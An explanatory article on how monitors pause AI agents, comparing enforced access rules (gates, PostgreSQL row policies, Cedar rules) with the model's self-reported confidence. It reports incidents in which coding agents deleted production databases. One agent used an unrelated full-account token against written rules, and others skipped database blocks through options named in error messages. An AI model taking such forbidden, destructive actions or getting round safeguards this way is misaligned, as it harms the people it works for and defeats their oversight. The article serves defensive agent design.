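# Pausing AI agents by access rules or by self-reported confidence

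## How a monitor decides to pause an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. Most of its actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function with named arguments, such as a database query or a refund. A run is everything the agent does on one task (research papers often call this a "trajectory"). Agents act on live systems, so a mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. Many developers therefore put a monitor between the agent and its tools. A monitor is a program outside the model that inspects a tool call before it runs and allows it, rejects it or pauses the run.

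A monitor can stop a call if it breaks an access rule or if the model reports too little confidence that the call is correct. An access rule is a written condition on who may do what to which data, and software checks it without the model's help. The two checks can easily give different results, since a model may report high confidence in a forbidden action or low confidence in a permitted one. Access rules are an old technology and behave predictably once written down. It is far less settled whether self-reported confidence is good enough to decide when an agent should halt.

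### Between the proposal and the execution

A language model can delete a database row only through the application around it. The model writes text that names a function and its arguments, and the application reads that text and runs the function. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company's developer guide to its current models, describes the same division even for calls that run in the background, with the application executing the tool and returning the result. The monitor acts after the model writes the call and before the application runs it.

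*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 papers, represents a run as a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations: s₀, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on. The monitor makes its decision after the agent proposes action aₜ and before that action runs and produces observation oₜ. It can read the proposed call and the full history up to that point.

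Where a check runs determines which actions it can catch. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide to its toolkit for building agents, explains that a check on the user's request runs only for the first agent in a chain, and a check on the final output runs only for the agent that writes it. Neither check would catch a deletion by an agent in the middle. OpenAI therefore tells developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

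### One call through two checks

Suppose a sales manager types "delete inactive customers". The agent looks at the customer table and proposes a call that would delete every customer who hasn't logged in for more than twelve months.

The company has two access rules. Nobody may delete a customer with an unpaid invoice, and any deletion of more than 100 customers needs a person's approval. The monitor applies these rules through a gate, a deterministic check of one proposed call based on the call's arguments and the current state of the database. The gate finds that 412 customers match the filter and nine of them have unpaid invoices, so the call fails. It would fail on every attempt against the same data, even if the model reported 99.9% confidence, because neither rule uses confidence.

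Suppose the monitor runs a confidence check on the same call. It prompts the model for the probability that the call does what the manager wanted, and the model outputs 95%. That is below the monitor's 98% threshold for pausing the agent, so the run halts and a person reviews the call. She points out that "inactive" means a closed account at this company, and that many good customers never log in. No access rule would have caught this mistake, because the manager was allowed to delete either group. The confidence check could easily have missed the unpaid invoices, though, if the agent had never queried the invoice table.

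The monitor can allow a call, reject it, or pause the run. If it allows the call, the tool runs and its result goes back to the model. If it rejects the call, the tool does not run and the model receives the reason, which here is the nine unpaid invoices. The agent can then exclude those customers and try again, but the 403 deletions in the new call trigger the rule about approval. The monitor then pauses the run and saves its state so that the run can resume after a decision. Low confidence usually leads to a pause too, because the agent cannot work out what to fix from a number alone.

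For security work, OpenAI similarly recommends that the monitor deny actions outside the written scope, such as destructive changes, and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones so that a person can decide. The monitor should also fail closed, meaning that the action does not run if the review times out.

### Calibration and discrimination

A threshold of 98% makes sense only if the model's stated confidence is related to whether its calls succeed. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the calls it gives 80% confidence succeed. Discrimination measures how well a score ranks successes above failures. A score can have one property without the other, as ten hypothetical tool calls show.

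| Call | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | success | 70% | 99% |
| 3 | success | 70% | 99% |
| 4 | success | 70% | 99% |
| 5 | success | 70% | 99% |
| 6 | success | 70% | 95% |
| 7 | success | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | failure | 70% | 95% |
| 9 | failure | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | failure | 70% | 90% |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and success rate across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by bin size. Score A has one bin, with a confidence of 70% and a success rate of 70%, so its ECE is 0. Score B has three bins. All five calls at 99% succeeded, a gap of 0.01. Two of the three calls at 95% succeeded, a gap of about 0.28. Both calls at 90% failed, a gap of 0.90. Score B's ECE is therefore 0.27, which is bad.

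The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The table contains 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a success and a failure. Score A ties on all of them and gets 0.5. Score B ranks 19 pairs correctly and ties on two, so its AUROC is 20/21, or about 0.95.

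The perfectly calibrated score is useless to a monitor because it is the same for all ten calls, so the monitor can only pause all of them or none. Lin and colleagues make the same point about any constant prediction equal to the overall success rate. Score B greatly overstates the chances of success, but a threshold of 98% would stop all three failures and pause only two calls that would have succeeded. A developer can find that threshold only by looking at past outcomes, because the scores don't match the actual chances of success.

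This happens in practice. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tests several scores, with random numbers as a baseline, on four text-classification datasets using Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The random numbers had an ECE of 0.223, slightly better than the 0.235 of the model's own stated confidence, even though the model's AUROC was much better, at 0.661 against 0.482. On ECE, the random numbers beat every method except one, which asks the model for its two most likely answers and a confidence for each. ECE also depends on the number and width of the bins, enough to change which method scores best, as Lin and colleagues note.

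Multiplying the confidence of each step in a run can give the wrong confidence for the whole run, even if every step has perfect calibration, because the steps may depend on each other. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps and one fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a probability of one half and the product is one quarter, but the run succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, the product is still one quarter, but the run never succeeds. Steps in a real run also depend on each other, because the agent builds each one on its earlier output.

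### Where the score comes from

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) defines the three main ways a developer can get a confidence score. Verbal confidence is the number, usually from 0 to 100, that the model states when asked. Log-probability confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its output tokens, the word fragments it writes. In one version, the model must label its answer "True" or "False", and the score is the probability it assigns to "True". The third method samples the model's answer repeatedly, perhaps 20 times, and uses the share of answers that agree. If 17 of 20 attempts at the customer deletion filtered on last login and three filtered on closed accounts, filtering on last login would score 0.85.

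Log-probabilities are available only if the vendor returns them, and this has become less common for the most capable models. The method in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (January 2026) could read them directly from OpenAI's models, but for Google's Gemini it had to use the Vertex AI cloud service because the native interface did not return them. OpenAI now tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request in which a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so developers can't get log-probabilities from them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes how to call Claude from code written for OpenAI's models, lists the same settings as ignored, so a request that includes them runs without an error but returns no probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues conclude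 that verbal confidence and repeated sampling are often the only options left.

Sampling is also a weak measure of confidence for agents. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, resampled each tool call five times. Two models from a widely used closed family repeated the identical call 94–96% of the time, so agreement carried almost no information and its AUROC was only 0.57–0.62, at five times the cost. Agreement worked much better for two open-weight models with more varied output, with an AUROC of 0.76–0.81. The repetition rate depends on the model, and a developer can measure it before paying for the extra samples, but a model that makes the same mistake all five times will still look certain.

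That leaves the verbal score, which takes little compute, works with any model and tends to run too high. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, Zhao and colleagues found that the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.598, close to guessing. They also had a second, open-weight model read the context and the proposed action, and used that model's log-probabilities as the score. With a large second model, this method reached 0.825 on the same solutions, its most favourable result. Pooled over five other datasets, with a smaller second model, its advantage over the agent's own report was 0.022. The method also failed on a benchmark where the errors were mostly omissions, which is unsurprising, since the second model cannot score a call that the agent never makes.

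Studies disagree somewhat about how much of the problem comes from having the model state its confidence. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B throughout and replaced its stated number with the log-probability of its verdict on whether the action was correct. AUROC rose by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. Merdjanovska and colleagues, using the same model, found that the log-probability of the chosen label did slightly worse than the stated number (0.623 against 0.661). The results are compatible because the probability that the model writes a label differs from the probability that the label is right, and only asking separately about correctness gives an estimate of the second. Log-probabilities can therefore help a developer who uses the ones from that separate question.

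### A threshold from costs

Once a monitor has a score, it needs a threshold for pausing the agent. The standard way to set one comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters, where refusing to read a smudged character was sometimes better than guessing. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and Chow (1970) analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. In this literature, "rejection" means withholding an answer, which for an agent corresponds to a pause, not to a gate rejecting a call.

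Suppose that a wrong action costs L, that a pause costs c in the reviewer's time and the delay, and that the reviewer is always right. Let p be the probability that the proposed call is correct. If the monitor lets the call run, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If it pauses, the cost is c whatever the call turns out to be. Acting is the cheaper choice, or at least no worse, when

(1 − p) × L ≤ c, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − c/L.

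With L = 1,000 and c = 20, the threshold is 0.98. A call with p = 0.95 has an expected cost of 50 if it runs and 20 if it waits, so the monitor should pause. At p = 0.99, the expected cost of running the call is only 10, so a pause would waste money. At exactly the threshold, the two choices cost the same. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule for the case where an error costs 1, which is to reject when the highest class probability is at most 1 − c. Dividing both costs by L puts the monitor's decision in that form, with a threshold of 1 − c/L.

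The threshold depends heavily on L. For an action with L = 40, it is 0.5. If a failure does no more harm than a pause, the monitor should never pause. For the deletion of a production database with no backup, L might be 100,000, and the threshold becomes 0.9998. At that confidence, a developer would expect one failure in 5,000 calls and would need many thousands of recorded outcomes to check whether the model's stated 99.98% was accurate. Nobody is likely to have that many, which is a good argument for an access rule that sends every such call to a person.

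The formula also assumes that p is a calibrated probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that p only needs to be on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors that move p across the threshold do matter, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Score B in the table is an example. With L = 200 and c = 20, the threshold is 0.90, so all ten calls run and the three failures cost 600. Pausing all ten would have cost 200.

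A simpler problem with verbal scores is that they take very few values. On SST-2, a standard dataset of film-review sentences, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidences, the highest being 0.98, and that more than half were exactly 0.95. A threshold of 0.98 would pause every prediction except those scored 0.98, and a threshold of 0.99 would pause them all. Moving between two neighbouring settings raised the share of refused predictions from 23.6% to 39.7% and accuracy from 97.9% to 98.7%. The researchers could smooth the scores by weighting each stated digit by its token probability, but that again requires log-probabilities, which are unavailable for many closed models.

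The costs are also guesses. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes that cost information is usually missing in practice, and for agents L varies from call to call. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong recipient. Two such calls can have the same risk of error but differ in how much they need a pause. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision should compare the expected outcome of intervening now with that of letting the run continue. Chow's rule captures this comparison only for a single step with known costs. A monitor can approximate it more closely by setting a separate threshold for each tool.

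The remaining assumption is that the reviewer never errs. Suppose instead that she approves a fraction e of wrong calls, and still approves all the right ones. The expected loss from a pause is then c plus the expected damage from the wrong calls she approves, (1 − p) × e × L, and the threshold becomes 1 − c/(L(1 − e)). If she misses half the errors, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.96. It falls because each pause prevents less damage while c stays the same, not because the agent is safer. If she approves 98% of wrong calls, the threshold reaches zero, and with these values of c and L, pausing is no longer worthwhile.

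## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's written rules prohibited this kind of action, and the model later wrote that it had guessed, so the case is relevant both to pausing agents by access rules and to pausing them by self-reported confidence.

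### The order of events

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the virtual disk that holds a database's files) at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. To do that, it needed an API token, a string that lets whoever holds it send commands to Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains.

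The agent then sent Railway one request from the command line, containing the instruction `volumeDelete` and the ID of the volume that held the production database. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume, leaving him with a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

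Press accounts differ on what the agent was doing. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) calls the task "infrastructure optimisation", and Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* calls it a minor issue in staging. Crane, the only first-hand source, wrote in his post only that the task was routine, so there is no good reason to prefer the more specific versions.

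When Crane posted, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes began when Cooper and Crane got in touch directly, not when the agent deleted the volume. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement with Monday's date, possibly because of time zones. Either way, PocketOS was without its data for roughly two days.

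### What Railway confirmed

Railway published its own post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the following Tuesday. In it, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reproduces the same command as Crane. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. He also writes that the customer has all its data again.

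Abdelwahab repeats that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but Railway would have seen only the request that reached its servers. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane is therefore the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch and the model's later explanation.

Crane and Railway disagree about token scope, or what a token allows its holder to do. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over everything. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, such as staging. Crane seems to have been wrong about that, although Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave too much access.

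A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, though. Railway's workspace and project tokens limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps that a user connects through a login. Crane's domains probably belonged to production services, and if so, a token limited to the production environment would still have reached the production volume. The call would have failed with a token that could only edit domains.

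Their accounts of the backups also differ but are compatible. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. A usable copy therefore existed, but Crane could not see it or restore it himself.

### Where a rule could have stopped the call

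| Safeguard | Did it exist on 24 April? | Did software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Yes, against guessing and against destructive git commands | No |
| Token scope | Yes, but this token covered the whole account | Yes, and the scope permitted the call |
| Separate environments | Yes, staging and production | Not against a token for the whole account |
| Confirmation in the API | No | No |
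| Isolated backups | Yes, Railway's off-site copies | Yes, but a backup can only help after the deletion |

A rule in a prompt is part of the model's input. It makes some actions less likely, but the model can still write a call that breaks it. An enforced rule blocks that call in software. Crane accurately describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing" and asks for enforcement in the API and the token system instead.

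The wording of PocketOS's rules was also a problem. The rule that the model later quoted forbids destructive git commands, such as a forced push, unless the user asks for them. Git manages versions of code, and a request to delete a volume is not a git command, so software that strictly enforced this rule would still have allowed the call. Another instruction told the model never to guess, which software can't check because the text of a tool call doesn't show whether the model guessed.

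Separating staging from production didn't prevent the deletion because the request named the volume by its ID, a string of letters and digits that doesn't show which environment the volume belongs to. A gate would have had to look up which service was using the volume. Software with access to Railway's records could have done this easily, and the result would have exposed the agent's mistake.

Whether a confirmation step in the API would have helped depends on who confirms. If the API had asked for a second request containing the volume's name, the agent could probably have looked up the name and sent it. Will Madden (2026) describes similar behavior in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. When a database tool blocks a risky command, he writes, its error message often names the option that skips the block, and agents use it. He blames this for the loss of 87 tables in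 a run that began with a request about a single field. Madden works for Prisma, which makes a tool for managing database structure, and he is promoting a new version of it. Crane accordingly wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent by text message or email.

Railway chose to delay permanent deletion. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from the dashboard already did. The company knew that the two kinds of deletion differed. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told a customer whose volume had been deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Under the new system, the volume is frozen for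 those 48 hours and administrators get an email with a link that cancels the deletion, according to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*.

The delay reduces the harm from a mistaken deletion but doesn't pause the agent. The call still succeeds, and an application that depends on the volume presumably stops working until somebody clicks the link. Suppose the delay cuts the loss from a wrong deletion from 100,000 to 1,000, while the loss from a pause is 20. Under Chow's rule, the confidence needed to proceed then falls from 0.9998 to 0.98. There is also a good case for delaying destructive actions even where a monitor exists, since the delay helps with mistakes the monitor misses.

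### Why SQL permissions would not have helped

Many developers would respond to this incident by giving the agent a read-only database account, which would not have prevented the deletion. A database server checks an account's permissions when it receives a statement in SQL, the language of database queries, so an agent with a read-only account gets an error if it tries to delete a table. The `volumeDelete` request went instead to Railway's infrastructure API, which manages the disks underneath the databases. Railway checked only the token's permissions and deleted the disk.

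The request also shows why a monitor's location matters. The agent didn't need a tool called "delete volume", because it could run shell commands and write the request itself. A monitor that checked only for tools with dangerous names would have missed the deletion, because the agent used an ordinary shell command. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, which here would be Railway's API, since every volume deletion has to pass through it. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own server for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and he writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent that also has a shell and finds an old token on the disk can bypass the server, much as this one bypassed the dashboard.

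### Whether a confidence threshold would have paused the agent

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. This explanation doesn't establish that the agent's confidence was low before the deletion, or that a monitor could have caught the mistake in time.

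The model's explanation is poor evidence of how confident it was before the deletion. The model wrote it on request, after the outcome was known, and its rules included an instruction not to guess. "I guessed" is a likely answer under those conditions, whether the model would have stated 60% or 99% confidence before the call. Futurism also warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. Nobody has reported a confidence reading from before the deletion, so we can't tell whether a threshold would have worked.

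The answer would probably have depended on the monitor's question. Asking whether the volume held only staging data might have produced a low confidence score, or led the agent to check. Asking generally whether the call was correct could easily have produced a high score, because deleting the volume may well have looked sensible to a model that treated it as a test copy. Zhao and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence on hard programming problems was barely better than guessing, which is a reason to expect little from the general question.

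The monitor would also have needed data on whether the volume was in production before it could set a threshold. The threshold for a production database with no backup would have paused the run at almost any stated confidence, much as an access rule would. API calls on a disposable test copy would have had a much lower threshold, so the call might have gone through. If the monitor had data showing that the volume was in production, it could have stopped the call without using the model's stated confidence.

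### Replit and Claude Opus 5

A similar loss occurred in July 2025, when an agent from Replit, a service for building software with AI, destroyed a founder's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the code. The accounts used here are second-hand and brief, consisting of one sentence in Danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* and a passing mention by Madden, so they support only a limited comparison. Whatever form the freeze took, it left the agent able to delete the data, as PocketOS's instructions did.

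A deletion in July 2026 is better documented, because the developer described it on Reddit. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to 28 July and reproduces the opening of his post, where he says it happened within ten minutes of his first trying Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) retells the post in Russian. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

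The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma does this with a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database address. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated files that left out two of them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

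The command's name doesn't suggest deletion, so a gate that searched for words such as "drop" or "delete" would have missed it. A better gate would compare the addresses of the scratch, or "shadow", database and the live one, and reject the call if they matched. Prisma's documentation warned against using the same address for both, but Madden describes no check that enforced the warning. Since version 6.15, Prisma has required a person's consent before running its most destructive commands for an agent, but emptying a shadow database still needed no consent. Prisma 8 removes the shadow database.

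SQL permissions could have helped in this case. Prisma emptied the tables through an ordinary database connection, so the database server would have rejected the operation if the agent's account had lacked the right to delete them.

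## Access rules in the database and at the tool gateway

A database can enforce access rules on every program that connects to it, but it can usually base them only on the connecting account. A check in front of the agent's tools can also use the tool's name, its arguments and the identity of the person who made the request. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a system that has both. AWS published the system as sample code, so it shows how the parts fit together but not how well they work for a real insurer.

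### From the login to the rows

The system is an assistant for querying insurance claims. Policyholders may see only their own claims, adjusters manage the claims assigned to them, and administrators may see everything. The agent has five tools, including `query_claims`, `get_claims_summary` and `text_to_sql`. It calls them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Every call passes through an AWS service called AgentCore Gateway.

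Suppose a policyholder asks to see her claims. She logs in through Cognito, AWS's login service, which issues a signed token containing her identity and her group, "policyholders". The service that hosts the agent checks this token before it opens a session, and the gateway checks it again when the agent calls `query_claims`. Both checks use her own identity. The model can't change her group by writing a different one, because the signature would no longer match.

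The gateway then runs an interceptor, a function written by the developer that can read and change a call before it reaches the tool. The interceptor looks up whether her group may use `query_claims` and returns an error if not. Otherwise, it exchanges her token for temporary AWS credentials for her group's role, then adds those credentials, her user ID and her region to the call.

Next, a policy engine checks the call against the company's written rules, using the group in her token and the region the interceptor added. If the engine allows the call, the tool queries the data with the temporary credentials. Lake Formation, AWS's permission system for stored data, removes any rows and columns the role may not read. A second interceptor can then remove sensitive details before the result goes back to the agent.

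The token identifies one person, but the interceptor chooses the role by group, and the simplified code in AWS's post uses only the group to get the credentials. If all policyholders share a role, the role alone can't separate one person's claims from another's. AWS writes that Lake Formation limits each policyholder to her own claims. A developer who copies the design should test this by logging in as two different policyholders and comparing the results.

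### Grants and row policies in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has a similar row filter. Its documentation chapter *Row Security Policies* describes two layers of permission. A grant gives a role (a database account or group of accounts) a type of access to a table or to some of its columns. A row policy then limits which rows that role can read or change.

In a claims database where every adjuster has an account in the group `adjusters`, the rules could look like this:

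```sql
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE ON claims TO adjusters;
ALTER TABLE claims ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_claims ON claims TO adjusters
    USING (adjuster = current_user);
```

The first line lets adjusters read and change claims but not delete them. The second turns on row security, which hides all rows from ordinary accounts until a policy grants access. The policy grants access to rows whose `adjuster` column matches the account sending the query. PostgreSQL applies this condition before the query's own conditions (except for some functions that are guaranteed not to leak data), so an agent can't get more rows by writing a broader query.

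Suppose the table holds five claims. Claims 1 and 2 are Alice's, and the other three are Ben's. An agent connected as Alice would get these results:

| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| Read all claims | Two rows, no error |
| Add up the value of all claims | The total for two claims, no error |
| Close claim 4, which is Ben's | Zero rows changed, no error |
| Reassign claim 1 to Ben | Error: the new row violates the policy |
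| Delete claim 1 | Error: permission denied |

A missing grant raises an error, and a monitor can pause the run on that error. A row policy on reads instead returns a normal-looking result with rows missing. If Alice asks for the total value of the company's claims, the agent will get the total for two claims out of five and may well report it as the company's total. A monitor that pauses only on errors won't detect this. A confidence check would probably miss it too, because the query was correct and nothing in the result shows that rows are missing.

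When PostgreSQL's `row_security` setting is `off`, a query raises an error if a policy would filter its results. This is useful where missing rows would be dangerous, such as in backups. The setting doesn't bypass the policy, so a monitor can use it safely. The monitor could try each query this way first and, if it fails, run it normally and flag to the agent that the result may be incomplete.

Some roles are exempt from row policies. Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass them. A table's owner normally bypasses them too, unless the owner turns on `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. The owner's exemption is easy to overlook because the account that creates a table owns it. An agent that connects with the account used to set up the database will read every row, regardless of the policies.

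Row policies also don't apply to `TRUNCATE`, the command that empties a whole table. `TRUNCATE` needs its own privilege, which `GRANT ALL` includes. One example in PostgreSQL's documentation gives every account all rights to a table and relies on row policies alone to protect it. The policies limit which rows each account can read, but any account could empty the table.

A policy that looks up permissions in a second table can also use an outdated value. In the PostgreSQL documentation's example, an administrator lowers a user's access level and then writes a secret into a row that the user could previously read. If the user's query is waiting for that row, it can return the secret, because PostgreSQL checks the user's old access level. A gate in a monitor has the same weakness if the data changes after the check, and a long pause makes such a change more likely. The monitor should check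 the call again after the pause.

### Permit and forbid rules at the gateway

The policy engine in AWS's claims system uses Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed. A Cedar rule names a principal (the user), an action (here, a tool) and a resource (here, the gateway), and can add conditions. AWS begins with a rule that lets every logged-in user call every tool, then blocks policyholders from the claims summary. In shortened form, the two rules are:

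```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"get_claims_summary",
  resource
) when {
  principal.getTag("cognito:groups") like "*policyholders*"
};
```

Cedar denies a call unless a `permit` rule matches it, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides any matching `permit`, whatever order the rules are in. Cedar denies a policyholder's call to `get_claims_summary` because it matches both the `permit` and the `forbid` rule, and allows an adjuster's call because it matches only the `permit`. One sentence in AWS's post mistakenly describes the `forbid` rule as permitting policyholders, but the code and the table of expected results show that it blocks them.

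Giving `forbid` precedence protects against a `permit` rule that is too broad, but it can also override a `permit` rule that somebody meant to keep. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. No gold customer can get a refund, because the second rule forbids every refund that the first permits. AWS translates the rules into mathematical formulas and checks them for such conflicts when a developer attaches them to a gateway.

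This analysis doesn't show whether the rules cover every case the company had in mind. AWS wants users in the EU to see only totals, not individual claims. Cedar can't look up a user's region, so the interceptor adds it to the call. A `forbid` rule then blocks `query_claims` and `get_claim_details` if the region is "EU". In the sample code, a user with no recorded region gets the value "UNKNOWN". No `forbid` rule matches that value, so the first `permit` rule lets the call through.

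This would happen to one of AWS's test users. The table of expected results has Cedar denying a call by `adjuster002`, a user in the EU, but the sample code's list of regions leaves that user out. As printed, the rules would allow the call. Cedar refuses calls by default, but that offers no protection once a rule permits everything. AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* recommends denying access when authorization can't be determined. A developer could do this by permitting individual claims only for a list of approved regions.

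The EU rule also omits `text_to_sql`. If that tool runs the queries it writes, an adjuster in the EU could use it to read individual claims, since Lake Formation filters by role, not region. A rule about tools must name every tool that can reach the data, while a row policy applies no matter which tool sends the query.

Cedar's decisions also depend on where its inputs come from. AWS points out that the model can't invent a customer's tier if the tier comes from the signed token, but the model writes the order quantity or the refund amount. A rule that caps refunds at $1,000 would still allow a $900 refund that should have been $90.

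The gateway also hides tools that its rules would always deny to a user. AWS presents this as a security benefit, and the shorter list can reduce mistakes in choosing a tool. But if the task needs a hidden tool, the agent may try a poor substitute that the gateway allows, and the monitor then gets no refusal that could trigger a pause.

### Adding a pause to an allow-or-deny engine

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", and the Cedar guide describes an application that either performs the operation or returns an error. A rule that requires a person's approval needs a third outcome, so the developer has to build the pause outside Cedar.

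Deleting 403 inactive customers, for example, needed a person's approval. A `forbid` rule blocks the deletion of more than 100 customers unless the call includes an approval. Cedar can't query the database, so the interceptor counts the matching customers and adds the number to the call. Cedar denies the call, and its response identifies the policy that caused the denial. The application recognises that a person can override this policy, so it saves the run and asks a reviewer. If she approves, the application records her decision and sends the call again. The interceptor adds the approval, and Cedar allows the call.

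The approval has to come from the application's records, because the model writes the tool's other arguments and could also write `approved: true`. The record must also identify the exact call, or the agent could use approval to delete one group of 403 customers to delete a different group.

AgentCore can now track approvals itself. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar evaluates each request separately, and that AWS's newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions on earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that permits a share sale only if a matching approval occurred within the previous hour. The engine still only allows or denies the sale, so another part of the application must request the approval and wait for it.

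### The agent's account and the user's rights

An agent can query data with its own account or with rights delegated by the user. Its own account often has access to everyone's data, so the agent's code is supposed to add a filter such as `WHERE department = 'Sales'`. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* calls this a single point of failure. A bug in the filter can expose all the data, and so can a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in text the agent reads.

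With delegated rights, the agent's credentials cover only what the user may see. In AWS's example, a sales employee's signed token includes her department. The agent exchanges the token for credentials that last 15 minutes and are tagged with the same department. AWS then rejects any request for another department's records in DynamoDB, one of its databases. The agent's own account has no access to that table, so leaving out a filter doesn't give the agent any extra records.

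Other services can also enforce their own access rules. For Salesforce, which stores customer records, AgentCore exchanges the user's identity for a Salesforce token limited to that user's access. Some services don't support this. In Bedrock Knowledge Bases, AWS's document search service, the agent's code still has to add the department filter. For stricter separation, AWS suggests a separate knowledge base for each department.

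A simpler form of delegation is to pass the user's original token to every service. AWS calls this impersonation and warns that each service may receive more access than it needs, so a compromised service could reuse the token elsewhere. The claims system avoids this by giving the tool narrower credentials. However, it puts them in the call's arguments, and the policy engine logs the full context of each decision, so a developer should check that the credentials don't end up in the logs.

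Delegated rights limit an agent to its user's access, but they don't prevent mistakes within it. Crane presumably had the right to delete PocketOS's volume, so an agent with all of his rights could have deleted it too. An agent should usually have fewer rights than its user. For example, an agent that only answers questions about claims doesn't need permission to change them.

### Scanning the contents of a call

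Cedar's rules apply to tools, users and named arguments, but a malicious command can be hidden inside an argument that looks harmless. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a monitor that searches for such commands. The monitor modifies the software libraries the agent uses to communicate with its model, so it can intercept a tool call before the call runs. It extracts all the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks, and applies the developer's own rules.

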